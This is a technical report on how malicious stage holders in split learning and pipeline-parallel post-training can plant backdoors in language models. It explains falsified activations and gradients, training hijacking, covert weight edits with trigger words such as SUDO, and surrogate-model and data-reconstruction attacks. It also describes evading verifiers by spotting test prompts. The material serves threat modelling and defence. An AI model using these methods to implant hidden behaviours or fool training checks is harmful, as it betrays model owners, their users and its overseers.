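# Securing pipeline-parallel post-training against implanted misbehaviour: what split learning research offers

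## How training works when different parties hold different layers

Split learning and pipeline parallelism both train one neural network on several machines, each of which holds only some of the network's layers. The machines pass intermediate results in one direction and corrections in the other. Split learning grew out of work on private data, such as when a hospital wants help training a model but cannot hand over its patients' records. Pipeline parallelism was developed to train models that do not fit on one chip. The arithmetic is the same in both, but who owns the machines can differ. Ownership is what matters for security, because a party that computes some of the layers can deliberately compute them wrongly to try to make the finished model misbehave.

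A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is divided into layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights and passes a new list, its activations, to the next layer. In a language model, the first layers turn text into numbers, and the last ones give a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training lowers the weight a little if the gradient is positive and raises it a little if the gradient is negative.

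A block of consecutive layers in the hands of one party is a stage, and that party is the stage holder.

### One training step, by hand

In a simple example, three parties in a row each hold a single weight. The first multiplies its input x by a, the second multiplies what it receives by b, and the third multiplies what it receives by c, so the output is y = c·b·a·x. The starting values are x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the target is 5, and the loss is ½(y − 5)².

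In the forward pass, the first holder computes 2 and sends it to the middle holder, which computes 3·2 = 6 and sends that to the last holder. The last holder multiplies by 1 and gets y = 6, which is too high by 1, so the loss is ½.

On the backward pass, the last holder starts from the slope of the loss at the output, y − 5 = 1. Each holder multiplies the incoming gradient by the number it received on the forward pass to get the gradient for its own weight. It also multiplies the incoming gradient by its weight to get the activation gradient, which it sends to the previous holder.

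| Holder | Received going forward | Sent forward | Received going back | Gradient for own weight | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (a = 2) | 1, the input | 2 | 3 | 3 | nothing |
| Middle (b = 3) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Last (c = 1) | 6 | 6, the output | 1, from the loss | 6 | 1 |

Now each holder moves its weight against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 1.97, b becomes 2.98 and c becomes 0.94. The output on the same input drops to about 5.52, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.13.

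Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, gave the first split learning algorithm. A data owner, Alice, runs the early layers and a computing centre, Bob, runs the rest, and neither needs to see the other's weights. Gupta and Raskar argued from the chain rule that applying Bob's layers to Alice's output is the same as applying the whole network, and that passing gradients back from Bob to Alice is likewise the same as passing them back through the whole network. Training therefore gives the same result as it would on one machine, provided the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. This also requires Alice and Bob to follow the algorithm, which includes no check that they do.

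Suppose the middle holder does not. It has three things to play with.

A dishonest holder of earlier layers can change what it sends forward. Suppose it sends 4 where the honest value is 6. The last holder gets y = 4, concludes that the output is too low, and raises c to 1.04, when honest training would have lowered it to 0.94. The last holder sees nothing wrong with the 4. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that even a stage that receives only zeros cannot establish on its own that someone tampered with them.

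The middle holder can change the gradient it sends back. Suppose it wants the first stage to output 4 on this input. It computes the gradient of ½(h − 4)² at the current value h = 2, which is −2, and sends −2 instead of 3. The first holder then raises a to 2.02. If this is repeated for long enough, a settles near 4, and the first holder has spent the whole run training towards the middle holder's target. This attack is called training hijacking.

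The middle holder can also change its own weight, b. The update rule gives 2.98, but b is stored on the middle holder's machine, so the holder can set it to any number. Setting it to 2.5 makes the output exactly 5 and the loss zero, so an illicit change need not raise the loss. One weight leaves little room to hide anything, so suppose the middle holder has a second weight, d. The first holder also passes along a number t, which is 1 if some rare word appears in the input and 0 otherwise, and the middle holder adds d·t to its output. If the rare word never occurs in the training data, t is always 0, so the gradient for d is always 0 and training leaves d at whatever value the middle holder chose. With d = 100 and the other weights at their starting values, the model outputs 6 on ordinary inputs and 106 when the word appears.

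False messages affect the finished model only through what the other holders learn from them, whereas b and d are part of the finished model. A holder that has changed its weights can still compute every later message correctly from the new weights, so a check that compares only its messages with its current weights will pass.

Real messages are much bigger than these. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) reports that the activations for a single sequence of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes, or nearly 17 million numbers, at each boundary between stages. Sending them over a 100-megabit home connection would take about five seconds, so systems that train over the internet compress them, in this case about a hundredfold.

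### The forms of split learning

Most research on attacks comes from split learning, and its results depend a good deal on who holds which end of the network. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main arrangements.

In the vanilla form, a client runs the network up to a chosen "cut layer" and sends that layer's activations (many papers call them "smashed data") to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server computes the loss, so the client must also send the labels (the right answers). In the toy case, the client would hold a and the server would hold b and c. The server is in a strong position because it knows the target, holds the output layers, and supplies every gradient the client receives.

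In the U-shaped form, the client holds the first and last layers and the server holds the middle ones. The server returns its activations to the client, which runs the last layers and computes the loss, so the labels stay with the client. Keeping them there matters more for language models than it did for X-rays. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the labels in fine-tuning are the input text shifted by one position, so a client that sends its labels has sent its text. Keeping the labels local doubles the traffic. The U-shaped server is split learning's closest equivalent to an intermediate pipeline stage, which sees neither the input text nor the generated output.

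Vertical split learning divides each input between parties. For example, one clinic has a patient's scans and another has the same patient's pathology results. Each clinic runs its own first layers, and a server combines the two sets of activations and runs the later layers. An attacker typically controls part of every input. A language model pipeline has no close equivalent, because each token's activations go through every stage in turn. Of the split learning results, those from vertical split learning therefore need the most care when applied to pipelines.

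Multi-hop split learning is essentially a pipeline. Several clients in sequence each train a part of the network and pass their outputs to the next, and the last client sends its activations to a server. People rarely use this form, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) covers it only in a supplement, with the less common variants. The paper also lists the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training among the general weaknesses of split learning.

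### Pipelines, replicas and federated learning

Pipeline parallelism is routine inside datacentres. Engineers split the model into stages, put each on a different device and feed in small portions of a batch one after another, so that the first stage can start on the next portion while the second works on the previous one. Data parallelism instead copies the model, gives each copy different data and combines the weight gradients after every step. Large runs mix these methods with others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips with four kinds of parallelism. Meta ran all of those chips, and the main worry was hardware failure.

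A pipeline can also have replicas, which are copies of the same stage on different machines. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the replicas of a stage share the same weights, each handles its own portion of the data, and activations and activation gradients flow between stages as before. To keep their weights the same, the replicas average either their weight gradients or the weights themselves. This averaging also lets a dishonest holder alter the weights on honest machines. If two replicas have b = 3 and a third sets it to 6, plain averaging leaves all three with 4, which is a smaller change than the attacker made.

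In federated learning, each party has the whole model, trains it on its own data and sends its update to a server, which averages everyone's updates. Researchers have developed many defences for this case, and most compare the updates with one another. If nine point roughly one way and a tenth points elsewhere, the server discards or shrinks the tenth. Lu and colleagues explain why these defences do not carry over directly to pipeline training. Many people who train this way can afford only one pipeline, so there is one message at each boundary and nothing to compare it with. Activations also vary more with the data than gradients do, so an average is a poor reference, and a defence has to work at every boundary rather than once per step. Replicas of the pipeline allow some comparison, though the messages being compared still come from different data.

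### Post-training and backdoors

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token over a very large amount of text. Post-training is any training applied after that. The most common kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which people collect prompts with good responses and train the model to produce those responses token by token, using the same forward and backward passes as in the toy case. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests among other things, often works this way too. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a score instead of a given response, is less convenient to run through a pipeline.

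A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a single unusual word. Cruder sabotage degrades the model for everyone and shows up in the loss. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model complies with 90 of 100 harmful requests that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. To interpret that rate, one also needs to know how often the model complies without the trigger and how often an unattacked model would comply, since ordinary fine-tuning can itself weaken some refusals. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor from a single intermediate stage of a pipeline.

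### Who trains this way in late 2026

Most people who train across machines they do not control want to build large models without renting a datacentre. Pluralis Research has gone furthest in opening a pipeline to strangers. It trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven replicated stages, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Contributors supplied the 330 machines, most of them consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Avraham and colleagues stress that no single party ever has the full weights. They see this as a way for contributors to keep a share in the model's value, and they cite further work meant to make the weights impossible to extract from the network. Lack of access to the full weights may be a drawback for anyone who has to inspect such a model for backdoors.

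Pluralis' latest listed run is Pluralis-13B, a systems test from September 2026. According to *What is Agora?*, machines in that run passed activations directly to one another instead of through central coordinating programs. The routing builds on SWARM, a 2023 design in which each portion of data takes a partly random path through the available machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that machines in SWARM exchange activations and gradients without any verification. An earlier Pluralis run, Node0, checked that participants were running the right code, but Snewin calls this form of verification weak.

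Cost is the other motive. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a run in which the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, with three replicas of each, on 48 single graphics cards in five American datacentres. The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, which showed that the system works but was far too little training to produce a useful model. Each participant needs one card, which costs about $1.25 an hour, compared with about $50 an hour in a rival project where every participant holds the whole model. Untrusted parties could not join the Orion-100B run. They could join the company's first public attempt, in June 2025, which collapsed almost immediately under a mixture of overload and adversarial attacks.

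All of that is pretraining. Post-training over the internet also exists, but in other forms. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that Nous Research post-trained the model on 24 nodes of its Psyche network. Psyche is a data-parallel system in which each node has the full model. Gensyn, some of whose researchers worked on the pipeline backdoor, ran a public reinforcement learning network in which each node trained its own complete model. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* currently lists no official swarms.

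Petals comes closest to fine-tuning a model through layers that other people host. Volunteers host blocks of a large model, and a user sends activations through them. According to the project's description on the Python package index (PyPI), fine-tuning updates only prompts or small add-on modules and leaves the hosted blocks unchanged. A malicious host could still send false activations or gradients, or secretly run different weights, but it has no training update of its own to corrupt. The project appears dormant. Its last code change was in September 2024, as of a May 2025 check by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

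So none of these projects has strangers each holding a stage and updating it during post-training. At Pluralis, Snewin even wants to be able to move checkpoints out of the network and into ordinary centralised software for fine-tuning. Decentralised training is also still small in scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the largest decentralised models of its time used about a thousandth of the computing power of centralised ones. Still, the separate components exist, and the reason for using a pipeline, that no participant can fit the whole model, applies to fine-tuning a very large open model as much as to pretraining one.

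## Setting down the threat: who holds what, and what they could want

Anyone planning to fine-tune a model with outside stage holders should first write down what they are worried about. Attack and defence papers make very different assumptions, often stated in a single paragraph near the front, and a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. This threat statement can fit in half a page and should cover the attacker's goal, the stage it holds, what it can change, what it knows, and whether it will still run part of the model when people use it.

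### What goes into the statement

An attacker might want to read the training data, wreck the training or implant a behaviour, and research on language model pipelines includes an example of each. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, studied a stage holder that does all its calculations correctly but keeps a copy of what passes through in order to read the data. Security researchers call such an attacker semi-honest, or honest-but-curious. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied one that tries to wreck the run by flipping the signs of the activations it sends forward and sending noise back. Ersoy and colleagues point out that anyone watching the loss will notice this, though they may not be able to tell who did it. Their own attacker wants to implant a backdoor, so it needs the loss to look normal. Some papers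 call these goals "targeted" and "untargeted", but a passage in the 2023 preprint by Lu and colleagues swaps the two terms, so it is safer to describe the goal in full.

What the attacker can see depends on which stage it holds. The holder of the first stage receives the text. The holder of the last stage computes the loss, so it needs the labels, which also give it the text. An intermediate holder receives only activations and activation gradients. Ersoy and colleagues chose an intermediate stage because attacking from there is harder, and left out the two ends because holders there can use known methods such as tampering with prompts. The threat model should also cover whether the attacker stays at one stage. In their preprint, Lu and colleagues let the attacker take over stages at random during training, but Dai and colleagues consider that assumption too strong. One fixed stage is a sensible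 default if each holder signs up for one, but a party that registers several machines may end up with several stages.

In the toy pipeline, the attacker could change three things: the activations it sent forward, the activation gradients it sent back, and its own weights. The threat statement should include all three unless something prevents the attacker from using one. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, concentrate on corrupted activations and gradients that interrupt training. Protection against those does not cover an attacker that edits its own weights.

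The statement's section on knowledge should list the base model's weights, how the owner divided the model into stages, the training data and the labels. Shabbir and colleagues report that attackers often do not need the real data, because a dataset with similar characteristics is enough. They also warn that many published attacks assume more access than a real attacker would have. However, some of those assumptions are true when the owner fine-tunes an open model, because anyone can download the base weights.

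Many split learning attacks require the final entry, presence at the time of use. In one that Liu and colleagues describe, a malicious client works out a "trigger vector" during training and later substitutes it for its own activations whenever it wants a particular answer. In another, PPoison, the client adds a small layer that it can switch on and off. Both work only if the attacker is still running its part of the model when the model is used, which is normal in split learning. After a post-training run, the owner is more likely to collect the weights and run the model elsewhere. The attacker can then no longer change the activations, so the trigger has to be something that a user can type.

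If the same parties go on to serve the model, a holder could train honestly, pass every check and swap in other weights afterwards. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, describe a split learning attack of this kind, in which the server puts the trigger into its own network only after training, so no check during the run would catch it.

### Matching split learning attackers to pipeline stages

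Split learning papers usually describe the attacker as a client or a server. Each role has a rough equivalent in a pipeline, except the client in vertical split learning.

| Split learning attacker | What it holds and sees | Nearest pipeline stage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, vanilla form | First layers and inputs, sometimes labels | First | The client owns its data; a first stage holder usually gets the data from the run's owner |
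| Server, vanilla form | All later layers and the labels | Last | The server holds most of the network and sends gradients straight to the first layers |
| Server, U-shaped form | Middle layers only | Intermediate | Both of the server's neighbours are the same client |
| Client, U-shaped form | First and last layers, inputs and labels | First and last together | In a pipeline this would usually take two colluding holders |
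| Client, vertical form | Part of every input | None | Every token's activations go through every pipeline stage |

Much of the backdoor research is about malicious clients. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a defence for vertical split learning, describes clients as the typical attackers, acting through their data or the activations they send. In the fuller threat model of *SecureSplit* (2026), the attacker controls one or more clients, has a small amount of labelled data, and puts triggers into its data or activations so that the server's layers produce the output it wants. Little of this fits an intermediate stage holder, which has no data of its own to poison. Lu and colleagues note that the data supplier in pipeline training is normally assumed to be completely trustworthy.

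Even the holder of the first stage is only loosely comparable to a split learning client. In some split learning set-ups only the server has the labels, and Khan and Michalas explain that the client must then infer them before it can build poisoned examples. The first stage of a language model receives the whole text, including the labels, so its holder does not need to infer them. But the holder cannot change the copy of the text that the last stage uses to compute the loss. It could insert a trigger into a prompt, but it would have to rely on the responses already in the data. This is an untested inference from the set-up.

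Split learning research also uses different models from those in post-training. The networks that Shabbir and colleagues list from attack and defence papers are dense or convolutional, such as the image classifier ResNet. Liu and colleagues mark the security methods in their survey that were designed for large language models or tested on them, and none of the poisoning attacks, backdoor attacks or detection methods is marked. Split learning experiments mostly train small networks from scratch, so an attacker can influence the network's internal representations while they form. Fine-tuning a pretrained model changes its existing representations much less, which probably makes it harder to retrain a neighbour's layers from outside and easier to predict what those layers will do.

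A classifier also gives the attacker a simpler target, because it has a fixed set of classes and a backdoor only has to send triggered inputs to one of them. Dullahan, one of the server attacks in Liu and colleagues' survey, groups activations into clusters, uses the centre of one as a stand-in for the target class, and trains the server's layers to send triggered inputs to that point. It is not obvious what point would correspond to "comply with harmful requests", a behaviour that can run over hundreds of tokens.

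The number of parties also matters. With one client and one server, a false gradient goes straight from the attacker to its victim, and the victim can run its own checks. In a four-stage pipeline, a false gradient from the third stage first changes the second stage's weights, and the first stage receives whatever the second computes from it. The owner of the run may not hold a stage, and so may never see the messages. Multi-hop split learning would be the best guide to this setting, but too few people have studied it.

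### Stealing data, and what an implanter can use from it

Research on attacks is mostly about extracting information. Three of Shabbir and colleagues' four classes of attack extract information, and the fourth is model manipulation, which includes backdoors. Liu and colleagues list seven classes, five of which extract information. Research on defences concentrates even more on this threat. Of the 23 defence papers that Shabbir and colleagues tabulate, 19 try to limit what an attacker can learn, and only four monitor training for misbehaviour. Three of those four check the gradients for signs of training hijacking, and the other, SafeSplit, checks for backdoors.

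The main kinds of theft are reconstruction, label inference and property inference. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the input from its activations, either by adjusting a guess until it produces matching activations or by training a second network to map activations back to inputs. In label inference, the attacker tries possible labels and keeps the ones whose gradients best match those it received, or sorts gradients and activations into groups that share a label. In property inference, the attacker trains a classifier to detect an attribute of the data, such as who wrote it, from the activations. Most of these methods work without interfering in training. An exception is feature-space hijacking, in which a server sends false gradients to push the client's layers towards activations that are easy to invert.

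Dai and colleagues tried to reconstruct training text from the activations in a pipeline. They divided each of three language models into six stages, fine-tuned them on text that included made-up personal records, and put a semi-honest attacker in the third stage. The attacker ran public Wikipedia text through the public base model, recorded the activations that its stage would receive, and trained a network to turn them back into text. It then applied that network to the activations it actually received, and recovered between 42% and 62% of email addresses exactly, depending on the model, and between 16% and 42% of phone numbers. Attackers further along the pipeline generally got worse results. When the attacker's network used an architecture from a different model family, the reconstructed text was far worse, and for two of the three models the attack almost completely failed.

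Someone who wants to implant a behaviour can use several of these techniques as preparation. The most useful is the surrogate model, which data thieves build to imitate the layers they cannot see. An implanter can use one to complete an imitation of the whole model, then train its own stage inside it until the trigger works. Label inference helps clients in split learning find examples of the class they want to attack. Reading the training text could help an intermediate stage holder choose a trigger that never appears in it, like the rare word in the toy pipeline. With a property classifier, the holder might even detect when a verifier is sending test prompts instead of ordinary data, and behave well during the test. These last two uses are inferences, and the attack by Ersoy and colleagues needed neither.

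If the base model is open, the attacker already has much of the surrogate. Split learning attackers often have to build theirs during the run. PCAT, an attack in Liu and colleagues' survey, trains its imitation client alongside the real one to keep up with it. In fine-tuning, the attacker can download the starting weights of every stage, and the real weights do not move far from them. Dai and colleagues compared the activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, was close to 1 in the early layers and stayed above 0.5 in the later ones. They fine-tuned for five passes over the data to make the models drift as far as possible. Similar activations do not guarantee that an implanted behaviour will carry over from the surrogate to the real model, but Ersoy and colleagues' attack, which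 starts from the public weights, shows that it can.

Ersoy and colleagues argue that the owner could not keep the base model secret, because decentralised training of a proprietary model would either expose it or require encryption with far too much overhead. There may be an exception if a network like Pluralis's both pretrained and post-trained a model, and nobody published the weights. Each holder would then know only its own stage, and an attacker would have to build the rest of its surrogate from the traffic, as in split learning.

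### Why privacy defences mostly miss implants

Researchers designed most split learning defences for semi-honest attackers, who follow the protocol but try to learn from the traffic. An implanter breaks the protocol and may not need to learn anything from the traffic. Shabbir and colleagues consider the field's focus on semi-honest attackers a serious weakness, and say that defending against malicious ones often calls for detection instead.

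The most common defence is for the sender to add random noise to its activations or gradients, often following differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. This does little to stop a backdoor in the receiver's weights. In the toy pipeline, the first holder could add noise to t, the number that signals the rare word. If the noise was small, the middle holder could treat any value above one half as 1, and its backdoor would still work. Stronger noise might hide the trigger, but it would also damage ordinary training.

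It is less clear whether decorrelation would help against backdoors. In this defence, the honest parties add a penalty to the loss when activations reveal the raw input. If the task does not depend on the trigger word, this penalty might remove some of the signal a backdoor relies on. Liu and colleagues mention a decorrelation method by Zou and colleagues that is meant to resist both backdoors and reconstruction. They also describe DualGuard, a privacy defence for language models that moves the client's layers away from the public pretrained weights so that an attacker's copy no longer matches. The same mismatch should also hurt an implanter's surrogate, though that is an inference.

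Homomorphic encryption allows a party to calculate with encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original numbers, but this does not guarantee that the party did the right calculation. A middle holder with d = 100 could apply it to encrypted activations just as well. Encrypting the weights too would stop the holder from reading them. But because these schemes allow addition, a holder that had worked out a harmful change from the public base model could, in principle, encrypt that change and add it to the weights without seeing them. Liu and colleagues judge that the method is too slow and requires too much communication for fine-tuning language models at present.

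Encryption can also hinder verification. A verifier must read the numbers to look for unusual activations or to check a holder's calculation by repeating it. It can't do this if the stages exchange and process only ciphertext and it has no key. Ordinary encryption of the network connection is harmless, because the parties at both ends have the unencrypted numbers and an honest one can give the verifier a copy. Noise causes a milder problem. To repeat a noisy calculation exactly, the verifier needs a record of the noise. Otherwise it has to accept a margin of error, and an attacker can hide small changes within it.

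### A four-stage run with one outside holder

For example, in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the owner fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, on conversations about finance. The model is split into four stages of four layers each, and the owner does not trust the holder of the second stage.

| Entry | Four-stage run |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the finished model answer harmful requests when the prompt ends with a trigger word, and behave normally otherwise |
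| Position | Second of four stages, for the whole run |
| What it can change | The activations it sends forward, the activation gradients it sends back, and its own weights |
| Knowledge | The public base weights, which layers it holds, and a public set of harmful requests with good and bad answers. The owner gives it no training text, labels or generated output |
| At the time of use | Gone. The owner has collected the weights, so the trigger has to arrive in the text |
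| Assumed honest | The suppliers of the data and the other three holders |

The attacker in the experiment used only its own weights. The statement still lists all three levers, because a real attacker could combine them.

Hiding the partition would not help much. Ersoy and colleagues note that an attacker that does not know which layers it will get can prepare a separate backdoor for each possible stage. This may not even be necessary, because the attacker needs its stage's starting weights to train, and it can identify its layers by comparing those weights with the public model.

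The owner does not give the second holder any training text, but Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the holder could recover much of it. Their attacker held the third of six stages, which is about as early in the model as the second of four. An owner with confidential data should therefore write a second threat statement in which the attacker's goal is to read the data, and should expect to need different defences for it.

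The attacker's goal is the entry that most needs changing for a real run. Ersoy and colleagues knew their trigger, the word SUDO, and the behaviour they were looking for, but an owner would know neither. The holder of a stage in a finance model might gain more from favourable advice about a particular investment than from instructions for making malware. The experiment tested only harmful requests, but the method does not obviously depend on them, since the attacker chooses the examples used to train its surrogate. A more realistic entry would be "any behaviour that a piece of text can switch on", which is much harder to test for.

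## Backdoors planted through what is sent to other parties

A stage holder can change layers on other people's machines only through the activation gradients it sends back and the activations it sends forward. Split learning researchers have used both to plant backdoors, usually with a malicious server sending the gradients or a malicious client sending the activations. An intermediate stage holder sends both, so its neighbours on either side are exposed. However, many of the published attacks produce backdoors that would not work once the owner has collected the weights.

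### Feature-space hijacking

In the toy pipeline, the middle holder could hijack the first because it knew what it wanted the first holder to output for a given input. A split learning server usually doesn't know this, because it never sees the client's images and so can't work out which false activations each image should get.

In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) got round this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell two collections of data apart. The server also needs some public, unlabelled examples of the same kind as the client's, such as faces if the client's data are faces.

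While the client thinks it is taking part in ordinary training, the server trains three other networks. A pilot network turns public images into activations, and an inverse network turns those activations back into images. The server trains these two together until the output images match the originals. The third network, a discriminator, receives activations from the pilot and the client, and learns to score the pilot's high and the client's low. The server sends the client the gradient that would raise the client's score. The client applies it as usual, and its activations gradually come to resemble the pilot's. The inverse network can then turn them back into the client's private images.

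Suppose the activations are single numbers, with the pilot's between 3 and 5 and the client's between 1 and 3. The discriminator learns to associate larger numbers with the pilot, so its gradients push the client's outputs up until the two ranges overlap. The server does not need to know which input produced which number. But the discriminator only compares the two sets of numbers, so it does not by itself determine which number the client outputs for a particular image.

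The server can do all this without knowing the client's architecture, its weights or even the task. Doing so stops the client's layers from learning the agreed task, which doesn't matter to someone stealing data but is a problem for someone planting a backdoor, because people have to want to use the finished model. Later server-side backdoors are mostly attempts to influence the client's layers without ruining the model.

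### Backdoors from the server's side

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) made the first attempt they knew of at a backdoor attack by the server. They used vanilla split learning, in which the server has the labels. The attacking server also knows the architecture of the client's layers and has its own data set, as large as a client's and from the same distribution. The trigger is an 8-by-8 patch of random pixels, which is big enough to work easily in ordinary data poisoning.

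They tried two designs. In the first, the server secretly runs a surrogate client, an extra copy of the client's layers with different starting weights, on poisoned images. It then trains on a weighted sum of the two clients' losses, α·L(honest) + (1 − α)·L(poisoned), and sends gradients to both clients. The second uses an autoencoder, here a network that turns clean activations into backdoored ones. To build it, the server privately trains two complete networks, one clean and one backdoored, and collects matching pairs of activations from them. During the real run, the server passes the client's activations through the autoencoder before feeding them to its own layers.

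Tajalli and colleagues tested three small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). The surrogate client did best on MNIST, the easiest task. With LeNet, an old, simple network, its success on MNIST passed 90% in some settings, but only when the client held few layers and the poisoned loss had 96% of the weight. When they moved the cut to the last of three positions, the attack failed completely. With ResNet9 on MNIST, success was close to zero in all but two settings, the better of which reached about 60%. On Fashion-MNIST, the surrogate client's best result was 78.6%, with a single client. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to this kind of poisoning.

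Judging by the formula for the surrogate client's loss, one reason may be that the poisoned loss does not depend on the honest client's activations, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. If the server differentiates the sum of the two losses in the ordinary way, the honest client receives only α times its honest gradient. The poison can then reach it only indirectly, through any changes the surrogate's images have caused in the server's layers.

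*How to backdoor split learning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) returns to using a discriminator. According to Liu and colleagues, the server trains a shadow model, its own stand-in for the client's layers, on similar data that includes the trigger, then uses the discriminator to pull the client's layers towards the shadow model. An auxiliary network keeps triggered and clean examples far apart, so that the difference carries over to the client's layers. Liu and colleagues class this as an attack for servers without labels. Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), who designed a rival attack in *IBAS*, point out that both the attack's success rate and the accuracy on the main task depend on how much public data the server has, and that accuracy suffers badly if there is too little.

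*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group's next attack, SFI, which is meant to fix that. SFI is named after its three steps: steal, finetune and implant.

1. To steal, the server trains honestly with the clients. After each client's turn, it freezes its own layers and trains a shadow model on a small public data set, in which some images carry a white square and a false label.
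2. To finetune, it leaves the clients out and trains the shadow model and its own layers together on that data set, until the pair does well on both the main task and the backdoor.
3. To implant, it freezes both and returns to the clients. A discriminator pulls their layers towards the shadow model, while the ordinary task loss, computed through the server's frozen layers, keeps them useful.

The experiments used ResNet18 and ten clients. For CIFAR-10, the server had 2,500 public images, 100 of them with the trigger. The attack's success rate was above 90% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the client held the network's first residual block. When the cut came just before that block, the rate fell to 88.5% on MNIST and 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The rate also varied by class, and was not much above 50% for some pairs of true and target classes in CIFAR-10.

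In *Chronic Poisoning*, the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 94.3%, so the model made about six times as many mistakes. The paper understates this effect on the main task by calling it limited. An owner who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice the drop.

IBAS drops the discriminator and, like Tajalli and colleagues' attacks, uses the vanilla form of split learning. During the first ten passes over the data, the server trains a "parrot model" on public images to imitate the client's layers, keeping its own layers frozen. After that, it replaces one in every 32 client activations with the parrot's activation for a triggered image, changes the label to the target class, and computes the loss and gradients as usual. Xi and colleagues tested IBAS on CIFAR-10 with a modified ResNet18 and 10,000 public images, and reran the older attacks on the same set-up.

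| Attack | Reported by | Who has the labels | Data and network | Attack success | Clean accuracy (without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | Xi and colleagues | Server | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet18 | 11.9% | 80.4% (87.2%) |
| Autoencoder | Xi and colleagues | Server | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet18 | 92.4% | 10.5% (87.2%) |
| SFI | Yu and colleagues | Not stated | MNIST, ResNet18 | 92.8% | 94.3% (99.1%) |
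| SFI | Yu and colleagues | Not stated | Fashion-MNIST, ResNet18 | 97.4% | 87.5% (92.6%) |
| SFI | Yu and colleagues | Not stated | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 91.8% | 88.2% (93.9%) |
| SFI | Xi and colleagues | Server | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet18 | 83.8% | 38.7% (87.2%) |
| IBAS | Xi and colleagues | Server | CIFAR-10, modified ResNet18 | 96.9% | 86.2% (87.2%) |

All the rows from Xi and colleagues use a small patch as the trigger. The autoencoder's 92.4% is weak evidence of a backdoor. With ten classes, a model that gives every image the same label scores about 10% on clean images, so this one probably outputs the target class for most images. The surrogate client's 11.9% is close to chance.

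SFI's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.2% in the paper that introduced it and 38.7% in a competing paper. The gap may come partly from the different network and cut, and partly from tuning. The table has no independent rerun of IBAS. For a trigger that blends a second picture into the image, *IBAS* reports 84% success in one place and 72% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up.

Liu and colleagues list SFI, like its predecessor, among the attacks for servers without labels. SFI's implant step uses the clients' true labels in the loss, but a client could in principle compute that part. Both *Chronic Poisoning* and *IBAS* describe their server as semi-honest, but it isn't in the usual sense, since it sends gradients for a loss that the clients never agreed to. Anyone checking whether a defence covers these attacks should therefore look at what the server does rather than how the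 papers describe it.

### Why one group found resistance and others did not

The most likely explanation is how well the server's stand-in imitates the client. Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client starts from its own random weights, and the server's layers train on activations from the surrogate and the honest client at the same time, so they can learn to handle two different encodings. The trigger may then work on images that pass through the surrogate but fail in the finished model, which contains the honest client's layers. The autoencoder has a similar fault, because it learns from two networks that the server trained privately, and their activations need not resemble the real client's.

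In SFI and IBAS, the server freezes its own layers while it trains the stand-in. Those layers have already adapted to the client's activations, so the stand-in can reduce its loss most easily by producing similar ones. Its poisoned activations are therefore close to what the real client would produce from triggered images.

One of Xi and colleagues' experiments supports this. When the client had three convolutional layers and the parrot only one, the patch trigger's success rate was 14%, about as low as with the surrogate client. With two layers in the parrot, it rose to 94%. But the comparison between the papers is inferred from their designs, and the papers differ in other ways. Tajalli and colleagues counted results over many combinations of network, cut and number of clients, many of them unfavourable. Both of SFI's cuts were near the front of ResNet18, leaving the server with most of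 the network.

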